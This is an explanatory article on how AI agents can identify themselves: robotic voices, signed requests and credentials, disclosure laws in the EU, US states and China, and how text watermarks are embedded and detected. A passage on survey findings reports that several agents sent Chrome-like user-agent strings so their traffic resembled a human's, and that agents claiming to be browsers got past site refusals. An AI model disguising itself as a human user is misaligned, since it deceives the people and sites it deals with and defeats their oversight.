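# Identifying AI Agents: Permanent Visible Marks or Verification on Demand

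## What does an AI agent show when it identifies itself?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions with little step-by-step human direction. It acts for a *principal*, the person or organisation that set the task, and comes from a *provider*, the company that develops it or offers it to users. Agents now make bookings, buy goods, fill in web forms, write posts and messages, and hold telephone conversations, mostly through channels that people built for each other. The person, website or other agent they deal with has to decide how to treat them. Security engineers call this party the *relying party*, because it relies on what the agent shows.

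There are two main kinds of proposals for making AI agents identifiable. A *persistent mark* is a sign that the agent carries in every interaction, whether or not anyone asks. It can be a spoken notice, a label, or a watermark, which is a statistical pattern hidden in generated content that a detector can find. *On-demand verification* is proof of identity or authority that the agent gives only when challenged. *Disclosure By Design* (2026), a paper on how conversational AI models reveal what they are, notes that the European Union's AI Act and a Californian law on bots already require some services to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system. Debates between the two approaches often conflate several questions, the first of which is what the agent should disclose.

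### A dinner table and two theatre tickets

Suppose Ruth asks her agent to arrange her Friday evening. Using a synthetic voice, the agent phones a restaurant and books a table for two at six. It then opens a theatre's website, picks two seats and pays with Ruth's card.

In May 2018 Google released Duplex, a system that phones hairdressers and restaurants to book appointments, speaking with human-like "ums" and pauses. Lamo and Calo (2019) observed in *Regulating Bot Speech* that a receptionist would be unlikely to know the caller was a machine unless Google disclosed it.

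Ruth's agent could disclose that it is an AI, which provider's agent it is, or who its principal is. These are separate facts, and different businesses need different ones. The receptionist may mainly want to know whether the caller is a person. The restaurant also wants a name for the booking, but whose name it is matters only if nobody turns up. The theatre may not care whether a person or an agent is buying the tickets, but it does care whether a single reseller is behind four hundred shopping baskets. The provider's name is useful when an agent misbehaves on a large scale and the website needs to complain to somebody or block a class of traffic.

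*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a technical way to make this separation. Software that requests a web page already sends a few lines of metadata, called headers, with the request. The proposal adds three headers, which give the agent's system and version, the user it represents, and its purpose. In the paper's example, the system is a named Claude model and the user is "anonymous". The theatre would learn whose product was visiting and that it represented a user, but not that the user was Ruth.

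Some of these facts are also easier to prove than others. A provider can prove that a request came from its own systems, and a bank can vouch for Ruth, but an agent has no equally simple way to prove that it is an AI. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity, just as an automated program can use a person's valid login. This hardly matters as long as nobody gains by posing as an agent, but it would matter if websites gave agents cheaper or faster service than people.

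### Early proposals: flags, labels and robotic voices

In the best-known early proposals, an agent discloses only that it is a machine. The AI researcher Toby Walsh suggested a "Turing Red Flag" law in *Turing's Red Flag*, an essay that circulated in October 2015, though later writers, including those of *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022), date it to 2016. The law would require designers to build autonomous systems that people are unlikely to mistake for anything else, and would require those systems to identify themselves at the start of any interaction. The second requirement also covers encounters between machines. For example, someone who sends a bot to negotiate for a car should be able to find out whether the dealer has also sent one.

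The name comes from the British Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person to walk ahead of every motor vehicle with a red flag. Walsh acknowledged that the Act restricted vehicles more than safety required, that the railways profited from it, and that the rule lapsed in 1896. Walsh wanted to keep the idea that the public deserves a warning while a technology is new, and accepted that society might repeal an AI version once such systems become ordinary. For telephone calls, Walsh imagined a recorded notice that a bot is about to speak, with the option of pressing 1 for a person.

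In a New York Times column in July 2017, the law professor Tim Wu proposed a "Blade Runner" law that would forbid anyone to deploy a program that hides its nature to pose as a human. Gorwa (2017) excerpted the column in *Please Prove You're Not a Robot* for the Oxford Internet Institute. Wu's complaints included bots that bought up seats for popular Broadway shows and software that flooded a US regulator with comments under stolen identities. A label reading "I am a robot" would have solved only part of each problem, because ticket sellers needed to know how many buyers they really had and the regulator needed to know whether the names were genuine.

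The most recent and most concrete proposal is *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025), by the security writer Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan. They argued that a verbal label is not enough for synthetic speech, because a listener may hear only a second of it, and it may be in any language. They wanted every talking AI to pass its voice through a ring modulator, a device that multiplies the sound by a steady low tone and gives it a metallic flutter. They suggested a frequency between 30 and 80 hertz and a minimum strength of 20 per cent. The Daleks in *Doctor Who* were voiced the same way, at about 30 hertz, so audiences already associate the effect with robots. Schneier and Raghavan needed only a 50-line program to produce their samples.

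Schneier and Raghavan hoped that the large companies whose software generates most synthetic speech would adopt the effect and that listeners would learn it quickly. They did not expect fraudsters to comply. Some readers who tried the samples on Schneier's blog were unconvinced. Several thought they heard a bad telephone line, and one with imperfect hearing could barely follow the strongest version. These are practical problems for a restaurant taking bookings in a noisy room.

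The restaurant would learn nothing about Ruth from any of these signs. Lamo and Calo accept that a duty to disclose bot status does not, on its face, unmask the person behind the bot, but they worry that enforcing it could. If an official or a platform accuses someone of running an unlabelled bot, that person may have to reveal their real identity to prove that the account is human.

### When, to whom and how much

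After deciding which fact an agent should disclose, a designer must make three more choices. The sign can always appear or appear only when requested. It can be readable by any person, by any machine, or only by an authorised checker. It can reveal a class ("AI agent", "agent of an adult cardholder"), a name, or a *pseudonym*, an identifier that stands for someone without naming them, like a car's number plate. These choices give eighteen combinations, and a designer can choose a different one for each fact.

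| Sign | When it appears | Who can read it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic voice | Always | Any person in earshot | A class: AI |
| Truthful answer to "Are you an AI?" | On challenge | Any person | A class: AI |
| Self-declared name in a web request | Always | Any machine | The provider's name, without proof |
| Digitally signed web request | Always | Any machine | The provider's name, with proof |
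| Registration number | Always | Anyone reads the number; only the registry can look up the owner | A pseudonym |
| Credential for the principal | On challenge | An authorised checker | A class, a pseudonym or a name |

The robotic voice and the credential in the last row are the clearest examples of a visible mark and on-demand verification, respectively. The rows between them combine features of both. A signed request, for instance, uses the same kind of cryptography as a credential, but the agent sends it with every message without being asked. Anyone can understand a truthful answer, but someone must first think to ask. *Disclosure By Design* favours building this kind of disclosure into the model's behaviour, because whoever deploys a model can easily remove a notice from the interface, and users may ignore the notice anyway.

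A single agent can also combine signs. Ruth's agent could speak to the restaurant in a robotic voice, sign its requests to the theatre, and keep her name in a credential that nobody opens unless the payment goes wrong.

### Signatures, credentials and what they leak

A *digital signature* is a short string computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to check where the message came from and whether it has been altered. The provider generates the two keys together, keeps one secret and publishes the other. Its software signs the message, and the theatre's server tests the signature using the message and the public key. The test fails if even one character of the message has changed, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a signature that passes. Passing the test therefore shows that the holder of the secret key signed this exact message,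 but not that the message is true or that an AI model wrote it.

A *credential* is a statement about somebody, signed with the same tool. Its *issuer* checks the applicant and signs the statement (some technical drafts call the issuer an "anchor"). Ruth's bank might confirm that she has an account and has allowed her agent to spend up to 200 euros, then sign a statement that says so and includes the agent's public key. When the agent reaches the checkout, the theatre sends it a random number that the theatre has never used before. The agent signs the number with its secret key and returns it with the credential. The theatre checks the bank's signature on the credential, then uses the public key in the credential to check the agent's signature on the number. Because the number is new each time, a thief who recorded an earlier exchange can't pass the check by replaying it.

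The theatre therefore trusts the bank rather than the agent, and a credential is no more reliable than the check the issuer made before signing it. The issuer may also need to cancel a credential later, for example if Ruth dismisses the agent or a thief steals its key. Cancelling a credential so that relying parties stop accepting it is called *revocation*. An issuer can publish a list of cancelled credentials, or it can issue credentials that expire within hours and refuse to renew any that should be cancelled. If the theatre instead asks the bank about each credential as it arrives, the bank learns where Ruth's agent shops.

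A related leak is *linkability*, the ability to tell that two interactions came from the same agent or principal. If the agent shows the same public key to the theatre and to the restaurant's online booking system, the two businesses can compare records and see, without knowing a name, that one customer dined at six and then went to a play. Once the theatre connects the key with the name on Ruth's payment card, the restaurant's record can be tied to her name too. A long-lived pseudonym such as this key therefore protects her less than it seems to, so designers who care about linkability give the agent a different pseudonym for each relying party.

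The receptionist can't do any of these checks by ear. A phone company or an app could do them for the restaurant and display the result, but without this help, a sign used on a phone call has to be one that a person can hear. The website instead needs a sign that its server can check, which rules out a robotic voice.

### Four tests for any design

*Accountability* means that someone who suffers harm can trace the interaction to a person or organisation that must answer for it. If an agent reserves ten tables under ten names and nobody turns up, it helps the restaurant little to have known that the caller was an AI. The restaurant needs a way to reach the principal, or at least a provider that can trace the principal.

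*Privacy* concerns what the relying party, the issuer and bystanders learn about the principal beyond what the transaction needs, including whether they can link separate transactions to the same principal (linkability). Even using an agent can be revealing. If a man uses one to make his calls because he has lost his speech, every receptionist who hears a robotic voice learns something about him.

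*Resistance to spoofing* covers attempts to pass as someone else, as an agent when human, or as a human when an agent. A signature works well against a stranger who falsely uses a provider's name, but it is no better than a label against an agent that shows no identification and passes for a person using a browser.

*Exposure to targeting* is the risk that an agent or its principal will face exclusion, hostility, worse terms or attack because others recognise the agent as an agent. Websites already give agents a reason not to identify themselves. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that about one site in five refuses an agent that declares itself as AI, and that most of these refusals disappear when the agent claims to be an ordinary browser.

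The tests conflict, but doing worse on one doesn't always mean doing better on another. Attaching Ruth's full name to everything her agent does would sacrifice her privacy but add little accountability unless someone had signed the name, since any other agent could also type "Ruth".

### What agents disclosed at the end of 2025

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of actual practice. The researchers selected 30 products from 95 candidates, keeping those that were publicly available, suited to general tasks, able to act with limited supervision, and prominent by some measure such as search traffic or the developer's valuation. Twelve were chat applications with tools, five worked mainly through a browser or a device's screen, and thirteen were platforms on which businesses build their own agents. For each product, the team filled in 45 fields,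 including whether the agent identifies itself as AI to people other than its user and how it identifies itself technically to websites. The team also sent its drafts to the companies but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries.

As of 31 December 2025, 21 of the 30 agents had no documented default for disclosing to users or third parties that they are AI. Staufer and colleagues used public information and did not test behaviour, so some of the 21 may identify themselves on every call, and an agent with a disclosure policy may fail to follow it. The business platforms generally leave disclosure to the customer who deploys the agent, so a restaurant would depend on a firm it has never heard of to tell it that the caller is an AI. Even where a policy exists, it may restrict what people do with the agent without making the agent identify itself. The entry for Anthropic's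 Claude Code, for example, cites a usage policy that forbids customers to use Claude to convince someone that they are talking to a human.

Seven of the 30 products published both the network addresses they use and a stable user-agent string, the line of text with which software names itself to a website. Six sent strings like those of the Chrome browser from home or local connections, so their traffic resembled a person's. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests, so at the end of 2025 it was the only one the theatre could have verified by signature if it came to buy Ruth's tickets.

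Nobody appears to have repeated the count since. The number of signers has probably grown, because Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, now runs a programme for agents that sign their requests, as *Proof-of-Agentness* describes. But signing remains voluntary. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) studied what agents unintentionally reveal to websites. They built a test site and had seven browsing agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum.

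The agents were identifiable by how they used the keyboard, mouse and page. ChatGPT Agent pasted text with the Windows shortcut while reporting that it was running on a Mac, and others jumped to a button with no mouse movement in between. A classifier trained on this behavior distinguished the agents from the students, and from one another, almost without error. In the same study, Cloudflare's bot detection caught one of the seven agents. Wang and colleagues caution that they covered few agents and tasks, and that future agents may behave more like people.

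## What do disclosure laws already require?

Providers can still choose whether their agents sign web requests, but in the European Union they must disclose that their agents are AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. Rules elsewhere are narrower and differ mainly in what triggers the duty to disclose. The trigger may be contact with a person, an intention to deceive, a direct question, the creation of synthetic content, or a visit to a website. An agent like Ruth's, which books a table by phone and buys theatre tickets online, may therefore have to identify itself for both tasks, one, or neither.

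### Article 50(1) and the Commission's guidelines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) apply Article 50(1) to agents, which the article itself does not mention. The Commission published them on 20 July, thirteen days before the article took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably start from them.

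The disclosure duty applies when four conditions hold. The software must be an AI system, which excludes a traditional out-of-office reply. It must be meant for a two-way exchange, though one message and one answer can be enough, and either side may begin. The exchange must be direct. If an employee has a chatbot draft an email, checks it properly and sends it, the employee is the one communicating, and the recipient need not be told about the chatbot. The duty still applies if an employee could have stepped in but didn't. Finally, there must be a natural person at the other end. Calls between two agents are not covered if their output is not intended to reach a person.

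According to the European Commission, an agent that meets these conditions must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. Its provider often can't know in advance whether a task will lead to a conversation with a person. In that case, the provider should build and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person, including an employee who replies on a company's behalf. The agent must also identify itself to its principal at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports a result.

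The duty to disclose the principal has the weaker legal basis. Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The European Commission adds the principal because, it argues, people need to know who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for what it does. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, lists agents among the systems that must disclose that they are AI but does not mention disclosing whom they act for.

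The guidelines also do not specify how precisely an agent must identify its principal. It could give a full name, a first name, or only "a private customer", and each option reveals a different amount about the principal. Until a court rules on this, a provider that withholds the name can argue that the Act itself does not require it.

In most cases, the European rule requires one prominent notice before the first exchange, not a mark that lasts for the whole interaction. The European Commission wants to avoid "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring a warning that is always there. But each new person needs their own notice, and some situations call for periodic reminders. These include dealings with children, financial and health advice, complaints handling, and cases where people need to stay aware of an agent's actions and keep control of them. The agent must also disclose what it is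 whenever somebody asks or the conversation suggests that they are confused.

The person must be able to perceive and understand the notice. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough. Neither is a machine-readable mark, such as metadata or a watermark, although Article 50(2) separately requires providers to put such marks on synthetic content. The European Commission also rejects vague wording, such as a generic reference to an "assistant", and purely technical wording, such as "this system uses LLMs". On the telephone, distinctive tones can support a spoken statement but can't replace it. The robotic voice that Schneier and Raghavan proposed would therefore be risky as an agent's only sign.

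The guidelines accept verifiable credentials as one way to make the disclosures. They suggest that an agent's signed statements of identity and authority could be stored in an EU Digital Identity Wallet, an app in which Europeans can keep official proofs about themselves, or in a similar wallet that the EU has proposed for businesses. Such a credential could carry both disclosures and let the recipient check them. It would satisfy the duty only if the person at the other end learned what it contained, so a receptionist on an ordinary phone line would still have to hear the notice.

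There are two exceptions. First, a provider does not have to arrange a notice if a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would find it obvious that they were dealing with an AI. This standard comes from EU consumer law, and the European Commission limits the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". People's general awareness that AI agents exist does not make any particular agent obvious. The exception covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers and a computer-controlled character in a single-player game, but not a helpdesk chatbot on a public website. A robot-like voice makes an agent more obvious, but it is only one of several factors.

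The other exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, such as an undercover AI. It does not cover hotlines and chatbots that the public uses to report crimes. So even if every provider obeyed the law, a caller that does not disclose being an AI could still be one.

A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever is lower. Systems already on the market got no extra time to comply with the rule. The EU granted them a grace period only for marking content, which lasts until 2 December 2026.

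### The restaurant and the theatre

The disclosure requirement clearly applies to Ruth's call to the restaurant, because the receptionist is a natural person, the conversation goes both ways, and the agent does the talking. At the start of the call, the agent must say that it is an AI and, if the Commission's reading is right, that it is calling for Ruth. If the receptionist hands the phone to the manager, the agent needs to tell the manager too.

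The agent's provider is responsible for all of this, even if it is based outside the EU. Ruth has no duty to the restaurant under the Act, which exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A company in her place would have no duty under Article 50(1) either, because that paragraph binds only providers. But a company that develops its own agent and runs it under its own name is a provider, so it has to build in the notice.

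Article 50(1) does not cover the ticket purchase, because no person interacts with the agent. The agent reads web pages, picks seats and submits a payment form, and the theatre's server handles the order without an employee. The article therefore does not stop the agent from looking like an ordinary browser. If the payment fails and the agent opens a chat with somebody at the box office, the duty to disclose begins with that chat. A note typed into a "special requests" box is harder to classify, because an employee may read it without replying.

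This does not address the theatre's main worry. A reseller's four hundred agents could fill four hundred baskets without contacting anybody. Even if each agent told the staff it was an AI, the theatre would learn little. It would need the agents to name their principal, and that part of the rule has the weaker legal basis.

### American rules on intent, questions and confusion

California's SB 1001 took effect in July 2019. *I Am Robot* (2019), by the law firm Perkins Coie, called it the first regulation of its kind in the United States. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it unlawful to use a bot online with the intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, if the user also means to deceive that person about the content of the communication and is trying to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the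 bot is a bot is not liable.

An honest agent in California can therefore choose not to disclose that it is an AI. Ruth's agent is really trying to buy two seats, so it deceives nobody about the content of its messages, and the law does not cover its telephone call, which is not online. The reseller's case is less clear. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *AB 410* (2025) records that the law's definition of a "person" includes companies, so a theatre could argue that agents posing as four hundred separate human customers had deceived it to obtain a sale.

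The committee was examining the California Legislature's *AB 410* (2025), which would have dropped the intent test from SB 1001. After the committee's amendments, the bill would have covered bots that act autonomously and that a reasonable person could take for human. Users would have had to make sure these bots disclosed their nature at first contact and answered truthfully when asked, much as in the EU. A later committee held the bill back on 29 August 2025, and SB 1001 kept its intent test.

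The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) chapter requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it if the consumer clearly and unambiguously asks whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. People in licensed or state-certified occupations must disclose it without being asked, but only in "high-risk" interactions, which collect sensitive data, such as health or financial records, or give advice on which someone might base a significant personal decision. The original rule in the Utah Code (2024) was broader and required upfront disclosure in all regulated services.

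Utah also offers businesses a safe harbour. The state will not act against a business whose AI clearly identifies itself at the outset and throughout the interaction. The basic duty is to disclose on demand, but a business that waits to be asked relies on its AI to recognise the question and answer it correctly. A persistent mark avoids that risk, so it is the safer choice for a cautious company.

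Maine's law, in force since 24 September 2025, requires businesses to disclose a chatbot to consumers if a reasonable consumer could not distinguish it from a live human, according to Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025). The EU has a similar exception for obvious cases, but it asks providers to justify leaving the notice out.

The Utah and Maine rules protect customers from a company's AI. But Ruth's agent speaks to a company on a customer's behalf, and neither state requires it to tell the restaurant anything. California's AB 1609, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026), also protects customers dealing with a company's AI. Businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to disclose their chatbots. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation End of Session Check In* says they will also have to let customers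 request a human during business hours and try to connect them within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day.

Most of the other state laws of 2026 concern companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists new statutes in Washington, Oregon, Nebraska and Idaho. None of the laws it surveys is written for an agent that contacts a business on a customer's behalf. Washington's law excludes general virtual assistants and some business bots, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026).

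One California measure does cover messages that people might send through an agent. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announced a law requiring public comments at local government meetings to come from real people, not AI bots. Tim Wu complained of a similar problem, software that flooded a regulator with comments. As the governor's office describes it, the law keeps bots out of the meeting, so an agent speaking for a resident would be excluded even if it were labeled.

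### Rules triggered by content or by a website visit

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, apply to the content an AI produces. They require a label that people can see or hear, such as a line of text or a spoken prompt. They also require a label in the file's metadata that includes the service provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Platforms that distribute the content must check for the metadata label and add a notice for their users.

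A user can ask the provider for a copy without the visible label. The provider may agree if it makes the user responsible for labelling and keeps a record of the recipient for at least six months. The authorities could then trace an unlabelled file, but someone who came across it would not learn where it came from. Ruth's agent would probably need an audible notice on the phone, because the rules cover synthetic speech. Its clicks on the theatre's website would produce no content to label.

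The *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require disclosure when a bot visits a website. Laurel Lee of Florida and two colleagues introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. News publishers are campaigning for it through the News/Media Alliance's *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Resource Center*.

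Lee's draft of the *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act*, dated 17 July 2026, defines "bot" to include AI agents. A "stealth bot" is one that uses a website without first disclosing its identity and purpose, for instance by sending a false user-agent string. The draft forbids deploying or directing a stealth bot only if its visits would probably harm or burden a site, technically or commercially. It separately forbids disguising a bot as a human user "in connection with a generative AI model or service". The Federal Trade Commission could seek up to $53,000 per violation, and state attorneys general could also sue.

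Unlike Article 50(1), this bill would cover the theatre's website. Buying two tickets would put little load on a server, but a theatre might argue that agents burden its *commercial* operation by skipping advertisements and offers of a programme and a drink. The ban on disguise could matter more. Some of the agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed sent user-agent strings like Chrome's, and a court would have to decide whether their makers had intentionally presented them as human users.

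The draft also has no exemption for private individuals. Since it applies to anyone who "directs" a stealth bot, Ruth might be liable for a burdensome visit even though she may not know what string her agent sends. The draft also requires an accurate declaration but no proof, so agents that comply would become easier to recognise, but others could copy their strings.

For Ruth's two errands, the rules lead to the following results.

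| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Telephone booking | Online ticket purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | In force | Notice at the start and a truthful answer if asked | Nothing, unless the agent contacts a member of staff |
| California, SB 1001 | In force | Nothing | Nothing for an honest purchase |
| Utah, consumer disclosure rules | In force | Nothing, because the AI is the customer's | Nothing, for the same reason |
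| China, labelling measures | In force | Probably an audible label | Nothing for clicks and form entries |
| US, Stealth Bot Prohibition Act | Bill | Nothing | Identity and purpose, if the visit burdens the site; no posing as a human user |

### Enforcement and compliance

Article 50(1) has applied for only four months, and no regulator appears to have announced a fine under it. National market surveillance authorities, which police products under EU law, will handle most enforcement. According to the European Commission, its AI Office is responsible for systems built by the same company that supplies the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI integrated into the largest online platforms and search engines. The first category includes many of the best-known agents, because companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build theirs on their own models.

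Anyone can complain to an authority, but a receptionist who mistakes an AI agent for a person has no reason to complain, so regulators will learn little from complaints about the most convincing agents. They could make test purchases, as consumer authorities do with other products, by hiring an agent and having it phone a number they control.

The best evidence on compliance, the index by Staufer and colleagues, predates the European rule. The business platforms in it generally left disclosure to their customers. A provider that offers a finished agent in the EU can no longer do this, because the European Commission holds it responsible for informing people regardless of who deploys the agent. Responsibility is less clear when a platform supplies only components. If a hotel chain builds an agent from them and runs it under its own name, the chain may be the provider. No comparable survey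 appears to have checked whether agents have disclosed what they are since August.

There seems to have been no public enforcement action under California's SB 1001 in more than seven years. The statute has no enforcement mechanism of its own, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding one through AB 410. Anyone bringing a case would also have to prove what the bot's user intended, and would have no case under the statute against a user who had disclosed the bot.

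Smaller penalties may be easier to collect. Utah's consumer protection division can impose up to 2,500 dollars per violation without going to court, and a system that handles thousands of conversations can produce thousands of violations. From January 2027, Oregon will let individuals sue operators of companion chatbots for 1,000 dollars per violation, according to Orrick. That gives users and their lawyers a reason to look for missing notices in companion chatbots, but it doesn't cover an agent that calls a restaurant.

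### The free-speech objection

In the United States, the First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. A law that makes a bot identify itself as a bot compels a statement from whoever speaks through it. Lamo and Calo examined this problem in *Regulating Bot Speech* while California was among the first states to legislate. They regard bots as a new medium that people use to inform, entertain and criticise, and they accept that a disclosure requirement looks harmless at first because it bans no message.

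Lamo and Calo's objections to a general disclosure rule are practical. The rule would be too broad, burdening comic and artistic bots along with fraudulent ones, and a label may ruin a work that depends on the audience's uncertainty. Enforcement may also unmask anonymous speakers. Once platforms can identify and label bots, they or other governments can use the same tools for censorship. Lamo and Calo therefore urged legislators to target particular harms in particular settings. SB 1001 is close to that advice because it covers only sales and elections and includes an intent test.

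The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised a similar objection to AB 410. It argued that a rule covering all chatbots, including ones that are neither malicious nor deceptive, serves no significant public interest and violates the First Amendment. It pointed out that some chatbots only deliver answers that people wrote in advance, and that people also write the code for the sophisticated ones.

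The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave three replies to free-speech concerns about AB 410. First, generative AI's output has only a loose connection to any human speaker. Programmers of a traditional bot decide what it will say, whereas developers of a generative model supply data and can't fully predict the result. Here the committee drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as technology comes between a person's choice and the expression. Second, courts often review disclosure duties less strictly than other restrictions on speech, and a bot under AB 410 could talk about anything after identifying itself. Third, the public has an important interest in knowing whether they are talking to a human wherever they might reasonably be mistaken. The committee conceded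 that a bot that closely follows one person's message could still carry that person's protected speech.

That concession matters a great deal for agents. A companion chatbot improvises, but Ruth's agent asks for a table for two at six because she told it to. The better it follows her instructions, the more its words are hers, so the argument from a loose connection is weakest for the agents that follow instructions best. The argument from lighter review is stronger, because a restaurant booking is a commercial dealing, and American courts have long given governments more room to require plain factual statements in commerce. "I am an AI" is short, factual and easy to add.

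A duty to name the principal would be harder to defend. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, and a person who has an agent post political arguments could invoke the same protection. An American legislature that copied the European Commission's full approach to agents would probably have to require agents to name their principals only in purchases, contracts and similar business. A duty to disclose only that the speaker is an AI could apply more widely, but it would still face Lamo and Calo's objection that enforcement may expose the person behind the account.

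## Can a watermark mark everything an agent does?

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text, and the usual method for text is a watermark. A watermark can be embedded only where an agent has free choices to make, and much of what agents do involves very few. If a watermark could go into everything an agent produces, including its clicks and payments, it would be the most complete persistent mark available, because it would not depend on anyone asking a question or noticing a label.

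### Green words and red words

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. A watermark changes how this draw is made.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a scheme that is still the easiest to follow. It adds four steps to the writing of each token:

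1. The software uses a secret rule, the key, to turn the previous token into a starting number for a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
3. The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws the next token using the adjusted scores.

The split changes with the previous token, so a word may be green in one place and red in another, and readers see ordinary prose. A cruder version banned red tokens, which would sometimes have stopped the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack". If green tokens get a bonus instead, the model still chooses a red token when it is almost certain, and the watermark mainly affects choices where several tokens would do equally well.

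A detector does not need the model. Anyone with the key can recreate each split, count the green tokens and compare the count with what chance would produce:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here g is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the text in tokens, and γ is the green share expected by chance. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens, and the denominator is the typical size of a random fluctuation. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested reporting a watermark when z is above 4. About three in 100,000 texts written without the key would pass that threshold.

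Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the watermark raises the green share of the text to 70 per cent. A message of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, then has 140 green tokens, compared with 100 expected by chance. The standard deviation is √50, about 7.1, so the count is about 5.7 standard deviations above chance (z ≈ 5.7) and the detector reports a watermark. A message of 20 tokens has 14 green tokens, compared with 10 expected by chance, and z is only about 1.8. Roughly one in 17 human messages of that length would have at least 14 green tokens by chance.

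At this strength, a text needs about 100 tokens to reach the threshold. A larger bonus would reduce that number, but 15 tokens would be too few even if every one were green.

A watermark is harder to detect in text that is short or predictable. Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected it in 98.4 per cent of 200-token passages from a small open model. Most of the passages they missed had low *entropy*, meaning the model had few plausible choices for the next token. Often it was reciting a human text it had memorised. Code has the same weakness, because the opening of a standard loop largely determines the rest of the line.

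The request Ruth's agent sends to buy two theatre seats fails on both counts. It contains a web address, a seat code, some payment details and little else, in a format that the theatre's server requires. The agent can't replace "row F" with a synonym that the watermark favours. Adding more required fields wouldn't help, since the agent couldn't choose their contents.

### The marks in current products

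SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, also works on the random draw but replaces the two lists with a tournament. The model draws several candidates for the next token from its usual probabilities. The candidates go through knockout rounds, and in each round the key and the last few tokens determine a new score for each remaining candidate. The winner becomes the next token. A detector with the key recomputes the scores and checks whether the chosen tokens scored higher than expected by chance.

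Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a game of Monopoly where players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of a die. The moves are as random to the players as dice rolls, but someone who knows pi can recognise the game afterwards. The method determines whether "overcast" or "grey" appears in a particular sentence, without favouring either word in general. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind used the watermark on part of Gemini's live traffic and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

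Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude would use a version of SynthID-Text. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including several that predate the EU rule. The watermark applies worldwide, and also when customers use Claude through another company's cloud. For six of the older models, it may be missing if a developer changes settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words. A business that builds its own agent on one of these models could therefore lose the watermark unintentionally.

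OpenAI chose a different system, textGrain. It marks eligible text from ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex in the EU, and business customers elsewhere can opt in (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with "significant limitations".

These marks may be no use to the person who gets the message. A restaurant that receives a suspicious email, for example, has no obvious place to get it checked. Each provider has its own key, so a Claude detector can't recognise text from ChatGPT. Anthropic offers its text detector only in a private preview, to some business customers and to bodies such as regulators, media organisations and researchers. Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public in October 2026, but *Google opens SynthID Detector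 to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) describes a tool for images, video and audio, not text.

Outsiders also cannot easily confirm that a watermark is present. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to confirm one in Claude without the key by repeatedly having the model write a number and then name one of four fruits. If a watermark is active, the digits just before the fruit affect the key's scores, so changing a digit should shift the choice of fruit. An established version of this test found no sign of a watermark in ten configurations, even though Anthropic had said the model was watermarked.

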